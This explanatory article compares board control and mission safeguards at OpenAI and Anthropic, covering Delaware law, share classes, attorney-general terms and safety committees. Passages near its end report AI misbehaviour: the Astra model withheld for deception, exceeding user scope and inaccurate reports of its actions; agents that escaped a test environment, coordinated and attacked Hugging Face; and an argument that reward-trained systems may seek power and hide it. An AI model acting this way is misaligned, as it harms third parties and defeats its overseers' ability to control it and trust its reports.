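# Board independence and key-person risk in mission-driven AI companies

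## What mission-driven AI companies are and what their boards do

A mission-driven AI company takes investors' money, but its legal documents commit it to a public purpose, and people the investors did not choose can put that purpose ahead of profit. The two main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation that has no owners and must spend its income on its stated purpose. Its purpose today is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic exists to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

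From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI ran its business as a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. It ended those caps in a restructuring completed in October 2025. At both companies, it is still an open question who controls the board, which decides what the mission means in practice and who runs the business.

### The board and its duties

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, a US state whose company law governs much of American business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, and it normally acts by majority vote. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, lists setting long-term strategy and hiring and dismissing executives among the board's tasks. The board also approves major transactions, some of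 which also need the shareholders' consent. Shareholders elect the directors and can ordinarily remove any of them with a majority of the votes, with or without a reason.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, and a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for breaching this duty. The duty of loyalty is stricter. Directors must act in good faith for the company and its shareholders and may not use their seats for personal gain, and a charter cannot exempt them from liability if they breach this duty.

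Delaware courts also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they act carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. The rule covers choosing and dismissing executives, so a board will seldom have to answer in court for dismissing a good chief executive or keeping a bad one. Any other accountability comes from whoever can replace the directors.

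### Why owners, managers and a mission can want different things

In economics, an agency problem arises when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but knows more about the work and wants something different. A chief executive may want a bigger company, higher pay or a safe job, while the shareholders want a return on their money. Ordinary companies have partial remedies. Shareholders can vote out directors who fail to keep the chief executive in check, and pay that rises with the share price gives directors and managers a financial interest in increasing the value of the owners' shares.

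A public mission adds an interest that those remedies do not cover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, about Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. According to Gadinis, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

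Giving people the power to refuse investors in order to protect a company's mission creates an agency problem. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls these guardians "agents without principals". Humanity, whom they are meant to serve, cannot elect or dismiss them, and its benefit has no market price on which to base their pay. Most critics expect the guardians to do too little, and the company to gradually put profit first because it needs new capital, its founders have their own plans and its employees hold shares.

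Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, and their main evidence is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board on which self-appointing directors could overrule it on the firm's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it enabled the partner to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same way. Their sample is very small, with only three companies that have guardians of this kind, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades without a public quarrel. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in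 the paper.

An AI company's value depends heavily on skilled people a rival can hire immediately, so losing a leader they would follow can put the whole business at risk. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The board reinstated him within days.

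### A nonprofit that controls a business

The oldest way to put a company's mission ahead of profit is for a nonprofit to own the company and appoint its board. The Mozilla Foundation, for instance, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. The corporation has no outside investors who could lose returns when the foundation puts its purpose first. OpenAI's case is harder because its nonprofit controls a business with billions of dollars from outside investors.

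Nonprofit directors usually choose their own successors, so the main outside check on them is a public official. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have made its nonprofit a large shareholder without control. Under pressure from Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

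Jennings's office had hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and its review took more than a year. Before closing it, the office obtained several commitments. One requires the directors of OpenAI's business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Another gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance. Few companies have a state official negotiating their directors' duties, and OpenAI has one only because it began as a nonprofit.

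A nonprofit can take donations or borrow, but it has no shares to sell, so it cannot offer investors part of its gains. By 2019, OpenAI's directors had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid structure in which a new partnership, OpenAI LP, would employ most of its staff and take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor in advance. The cap was 100 times the investment in the first round, and OpenAI expected it to be lower in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

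An investor who puts in an amount *I* under a cap of *m* times that amount receives the smaller of *m* × *I* and *V*, the investment's total share of profits over the years. The nonprofit receives the rest of *V*. TechCrunch's report on the launch used the example of a $10 million stake, which could return at most $1 billion under a cap of 100 times. The investor would have kept all of a $400 million profit share, but only $1 billion of a $3 billion share, with the other $2 billion going to the nonprofit.

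Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), a recorded talk at Stanford, that the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed to investors and employees. To limit conflicts of interest on the board, OpenAI's terms allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

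TechCrunch objected at the time that capping returns at 100 times an investment was hardly a limit, and that 10 or 20 times might have served as well. The objection is partly right, because until a stake approaches the cap, its owner has the same incentives as any other investor. The cap therefore does little to reduce the pressure for profit in the years when a young company makes its formative choices. Its main effect was to determine who would own an enormous fortune if the company ever made one. Even that was less fixed than it looked. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in just under four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change.

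According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI removed the caps at least partly because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on their removal. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. All shareholders now hold the same ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation held 26% when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion.

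*Built to benefit everyone*, by board chair Bret Taylor (2025), presented the exchange as a gain for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". In return, the Foundation gave up its right to all of an investor's profits above the ceiling. With ordinary stock, it gains about 26 cents from each further dollar of the company's value, plus any proceeds from a warrant, which is a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI does very well but falls short of the wealth its founders described in 2019. If the company ever reaches that scale, the old terms would have given the Foundation far more.

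### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, directors and no limit on returns. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders, and may look after customers, employees or the public only as a means to that end. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of a PBC must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The subchapter contains no formula for weighing these against each other.

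Enforcement is weak at almost every step. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected humanity cannot sue its directors for failing to strike the balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. In an unlisted company the size of OpenAI Group in October 2025, that stake would be worth about $10 billion. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. This lower threshold has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), so any moderately large investor can now sue over its mission.

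Such a suit is hard to win because the Delaware Code treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director's decision an interested one. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but its board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

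Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but no court there ruled on what PBC directors owe until 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender that ran short of cash in early 2025. Greco and Guarnera (2026) recount in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that would let two existing lenders raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not properly searched the market for a better deal. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must pursue the best price reasonably available. The court dismissed the claims in July 2026, holding that PBC directors have no duty to focus solely on price.

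The shareholders lost largely because they conceded that the committee was independent and complained only about money, without challenging how it balanced the other interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". That protection covers a board that turns down a profitable product for safety reasons, and it would also cover one that released the product after carefully discussing the risks, so the PBC form allows directors to put the mission first but does very little to make them do so.

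Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that PBC status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. There is little experience to judge by because few PBCs are publicly traded. Those Ortutay names include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Because courts are so unlikely to correct the balance that directors strike, it matters a great deal who chooses the directors. Delaware law lets companies decide this. A charter may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and the power to remove those directors without cause then belongs to the same holders, however small their financial stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on special rights of this sort. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, and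 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

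## How OpenAI's nonprofit appoints its board

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation choose one another and the whole board of OpenAI Group. The bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, made the directors the nonprofit's only members. Only members could elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set their number and amend the bylaws, so a majority of the board could replace the minority at any time.

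The board must have changed some of those rules since, because the bylaws allowed at most seven directors and the Foundation now has eleven. But the agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives nobody outside the board a say in who joins it.

OpenAI's board was small in its early years. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs at the founding in December 2015. Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined in 2017, when his organisation gave OpenAI $30 million. The nonprofit's board had direct authority over the business, so in November 2023 its members could dismiss Altman as chief executive by their own vote. The Group now has its own board, with the usual power to hire and dismiss executives. If the Foundation wanted a different chief executive, it would have to persuade the Group's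 directors or replace them.

### The special shares and the 26% stake

The Foundation's power over the Group comes from Class N common stock, a special class of shares that only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. The Foundation can also remove directors, but according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, the Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements.

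The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, not its ordinary shares, which made up about 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Without the Class N stock, it would be a large minority shareholder with a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft, which held roughly 27%.

The ordinary shares do help the Foundation protect directors it has already appointed. If every share carries one vote, the other holders have 74% of the votes and need 66.7% to remove a director whom the Foundation supports. They would need about nine-tenths of their shares to vote for removal, which is impossible without Microsoft at the October 2025 holdings. The Foundation cannot block a removal alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes, and its stake shrinks whenever the Group sells new stock. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that a $122 billion funding round in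 March 2026 would have cut the stake to 22.3% if all the money bought new shares. The other holders would then need about 86% of their shares to vote for removal.

Owning so much of the company also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want fast growth. *Not For Private Gain* warned that the warrant's tenfold threshold could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

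Clause 7 of the memorandum protects the Class N rights from the Group's management and other investors. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the company or its main assets, to issue more Class N stock, or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. The clause does not protect these rights from the Foundation's own board, which may give up the Class N stock. Under clause 19, the board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction in the Class N rights. That leaves time to go to court, but the clause does not require the attorney general's consent.

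### Who sits on the two boards

In October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors. Nine of them also made up the whole voting board of OpenAI Group. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attended the Group's meetings as nonvoting observers.

| Foundation director | Background | Vote on the Group board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots; former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Yes |
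| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Investor, of Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |
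| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the US bank BNY; former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | No |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser at the US government's AI standards centre | No |

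The present board began with the settlement that ended the 2023 crisis. According to Reuters' *Who are OpenAI's new board members?*, Altman returned as chief executive with a board of three: Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary who has since left. Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman joined in 2024, when Altman also regained his seat.

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said they had led large institutions through technological change, and also mentioned their philanthropy. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the choice as preparation for an IPO, possibly in 2027. Both explanations could be true, but experience running a listed bank is more useful to the Group than to a charity. Their banks are also OpenAI customers.

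Christiano's appointment on 9 September was of a different kind. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He also contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". He remains a government adviser, and in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

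In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because he believed OpenAI could considerably reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He put that risk at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, as a rough statement of his beliefs rather than the output of a model. He argued that once AI can do all the work of AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He also argued that developers train their systems to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

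Some of Christiano's colleagues in AI safety saw his appointment differently. One person commenting on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, to act with less integrity. This is hard to test from outside, though Christiano's public risk estimates show that he did not have to play down the danger to get the seat.

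The appointment also settled a deadline set by both attorneys general, who had required a second director, besides Kolter, to be sitting only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had said that a Foundation director would "transition" off the Group's board, and clause 14 of California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which read literally means someone who was already a director in October 2025. The condition published by the Delaware Department of Justice is looser and requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the Group's board, which Christiano's arrival achieved. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that campaigners published in October 2026, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement. But because OpenAI added a new director instead of moving an existing one, the number of people voting on both boards stayed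 at nine, up from seven when the restructuring closed.

### What the attorneys general required

California set out its terms in a signed agreement of 28 clauses, and Delaware set out its terms in a statement that its attorney general would not object to the restructuring. The two sets of terms overlap almost entirely.

Under clauses 3 to 5, the Group's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves. The Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain welcomed the publication requirement but pointed out that the promise is not in the Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would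 bind the company.

Clause 8 contains the same rule that Delaware obtained, which requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On everything else, they balance interests as directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily do. The rule's scope therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not published a definition. Delaying a model because it helps people write computer viruses is clearly a safety issue. It is unclear whether lobbying against a safety law is one, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover such lobbying.

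Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require changes to make a model safer, "up to and including halting the release", even when the model is within the company's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and the Group must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to show that contract to California's attorney general but not to the public. A board resolution from September 2024, also unpublished, sets out the committee's powers in detail.

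The committee's chair, currently Kolter, must be a Foundation director who is not on the Group's board. The memorandum does not set this requirement for the other members. The chair may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive. According to OpenAI, Kolter joined Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Altman on the committee in 2024. All five are now voting members of the Group's board, though Altman has since left the committee.

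Clauses 15, 16 and 21 regulate the people who serve both organisations. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, and the Group's own board decides who qualifies. The Group must have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, made up only of independent directors. Anyone on both boards must attend yearly training on the duties owed to each, including when to put the nonprofit first. The Group's chief compliance officer, who is an employee of the business, gives this training with outside lawyers.

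The Group must also give the Foundation staff, research and technology free of charge (clause 13), publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission (clause 17) and send senior managers to meet the attorney general's office every quarter if asked (clause 18). Courts in San Francisco settle disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of employees conducts the first review. The group evaluates risks and safeguards, "making recommendations to leadership" (OpenAI, 2025). According to Stokel-Walker, Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates then makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay or stop them.

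The committee's power depends on what happens when it does nothing. If the unpublished contract requires its approval for each major release, Altman cannot go ahead without it. If the committee only has a right to object, a model is released unless part-time directors notice a problem in time. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests the stronger arrangement, as does Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data "prior to final review" had held a model back many other times, and that nobody had resisted. This is evidence that the committee uses its power, but it is the chair's own account, and neither the models nor the reasons for the delays are public.

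OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, so it describes neither the two-board structure nor the committee's power to halt a release that is within the risk limits. It also left the safeguards for models at the highest risk level to a later revision. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages severe risks, and in August it announced that it would revise the document. By the beginning of September it had classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level, and Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. Until OpenAI revises the framework, the people making the decision have more discretion than the policy was meant to allow.

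On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

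Jain explained that decision, but the published accounts do not identify whether Altman, a delegate, the Safety and Security Committee or someone else made it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision", meaning that no government took part. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety results at some commercial cost, since users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But it does not show that the Foundation can make OpenAI do so when the chief executive disagrees. Jackson concludes that no private company should have the final say, because rivals under the same commercial pressure may choose differently.

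### The same people on both boards

Critics of the structure mostly accept that the Foundation's powers are real on paper, but doubt that its directors will use them. Removing a Group director takes six votes if all eleven Foundation directors take part. Only two of the eleven, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the Group's board, so at least four of the others would have to vote against a fellow Group director or themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the business, the power to appoint and remove is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would then mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

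Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 terms are better than the earlier plan for a nonprofit that would mainly give out grants. But she says that for directors who serve on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Several of these directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI.

OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. This reasoning has some merit, since directors who attend the Group's meetings know what it is building without relying on its managers' summaries, and two separate boards could deadlock in an emergency. But it assumes that the mission and the business seldom conflict, and the Foundation's control matters most when they do. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters,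 2025) reports that the company did not respond when asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence. The closest thing to an answer since then is the OpenAI Foundation's statement, when Christiano was appointed, that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

A second complaint is that the committee lacks capacity. Its part-time directors oversee a company with thousands of employees. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, including a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and was still looking for an executive director. At the trial in May, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any employee was assigned to oversee the Group.

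*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and treats proper staffing of the committee as a duty under the memorandum, though no clause explicitly requires it. Clause 13 obliges the Group to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Since the Foundation can get more staff by asking, if the committee lacks staff, it is more likely that the directors have not asked, and the complaint is again about who the directors are.

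The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, but it can act only on problems that somebody reports to it, so it depends on staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard of the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

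The company has also reorganised the employees the committee depends on for information. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The OECD's entry places this after the Hugging Face attack, whereas *OpenAI Report Card* places it right before, as if it might have contributed. OpenAI may have changed how it words its mission in other statements, but clause 3 of the memorandum kept the wording already in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the campaigners' claim that the restructuring removed safety from the mission should be qualified.

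The attorneys general accepted the overlap and tried to limit its effects with the two Foundation-only directors, the training and the mission-only rule on safety. Jennings said the result "requires primacy for safety and security". The attorneys general also kept the power to act themselves. Not For Private Gain interprets the law as allowing them to intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Both have said they will watch the company, and Jennings said her office was "not shy" about going to court. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing Politico, reports that Bonta's office in California is investigating the Hugging Face attack.

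## How a trust and the founders share Anthropic's board

Two bodies control who sits on Anthropic's board, whereas a single nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, has enough votes to choose the other three. Anthropic described this "novel capital and corporate governance structure" in the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the final prospectus kept the same split, which has been in force since the shares were listed in November.

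### Why Anthropic created the Trust

The co-founders left OpenAI in 2020. An early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for a 2021 funding round. Anthropic announced the present version in 2023.

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's explanation of its reasoning, starts from externalities, which are the effects, good or bad, of a transaction on people who had no part in it. Pollution is the usual example. The general public cannot bargain with a company over the effects of its conduct the way customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including threats to humanity as a whole, before laws were in place to deal with them. Directors of a public benefit corporation may take these into account, but they still answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of shareholder,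 a trust with no interest in profit.

The Trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law exists to pursue a stated aim instead of benefiting named people, and its aim is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic expected them to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and concentrate on rare, far-reaching questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

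Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages. The number of directors it could elect grew with time and with the money the company raised, and was to reach a majority of the board within four years. The company argued that young firms work best when few people have a say in running them, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct an experimental design. According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

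### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares come in five classes, and only two of them earn money for their holders.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | All general shareholder matters, including the election of three directors; one vote per share, 49.9% in total | A share of profits |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
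| T | The Trust (a single share) | The election and removal of four directors | Nothing |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the vote | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |

Anthropic's Class N stock gives holders no say in general votes, whereas OpenAI's stock of the same name gives the OpenAI Foundation its power to appoint directors. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google held 13.4%, but neither has a say in general votes. Google and six other technology companies, most of them suppliers of chips or computing capacity, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

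Suppliers can still have influence through their contracts. Some of these determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing or what happens if it does not pay its rent. As Zinner points out, having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The co-founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic gave a charitable fund 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven co-founders together own about a tenth of that total. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general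 vote, and selling new stock cannot dilute it.

If shareholders proposed an annual outside audit of Anthropic's safety work and the Founder LLC opposed it, the proposal would fail with 49.9% of the vote even if every Class A share supported it. The same split applies to the vote for the three directors whom shareholders elect in the general vote. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

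Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's four seats are separate powers, not shares of one vote that can be added together. The Trust has no vote on general shareholder matters, and the Founder LLC has no vote in the election of the Trust's four directors. But together they can elect the entire board, so outside shareholders cannot be sure of choosing even one director.

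### How the founders cast their vote

The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post on a draft of the filing. If all seven take part, the Amodeis need two of the other five for a majority.

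If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F share adds 30.06 percentage points to the Class A holders' 29.94, for a total of 60% in favour.

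The founders also vote in that group with their own Class A shares. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, meaning permanent authority to vote their shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proxies were among the documents filed with the prospectus. These extra votes could matter in a deadlock or after the Class F share has ended, but they matter little while a majority of the founders agree, because the Class F share is then enough to win.

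### The seven seats

| Director | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Class F and Class A |
| Daniela Amodei, chair | President and co-founder | Class F and Class A |
| Not yet named in the September draft of the filing | | Class F and Class A |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | White House official in Donald Trump's first term | The Trust |
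| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant in early October 2026 | | The Trust |

Before the listing, the private investors who held Anthropic's preferred stock elected a director, Yasmin Razavi. Since the listing, the Founder LLC has had the deciding vote on the corresponding seat. The Trust has the same number of seats as before.

One of the Trust's seats has been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. Narasimhan had joined in April, so the Trust's directors were a majority of the sitting board for only weeks. By October the Trust had not replaced Kreps, and the board had three Trust directors and three others.

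An even split could give the chief executive the deciding vote. Under the charter in force before the listing, he could break tied votes as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to the online post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei could have settled most disagreements between the Trust's directors and the rest. The conflict-of-interest condition would have stopped him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have dismissed him anyway. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, and it is unclear whether that charter keeps the tie-breaking rule. If it does, the trustees give the chief executive more power for as long as they leave a seat empty.

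The Trust also has a less secure hold on its fourth seat than on the other three because, according to Zinner, that seat needs an additional approval. Three directors are one short of a majority, so the balance of power on the board could depend on whoever gives that approval.

### Committees and controlled-company status

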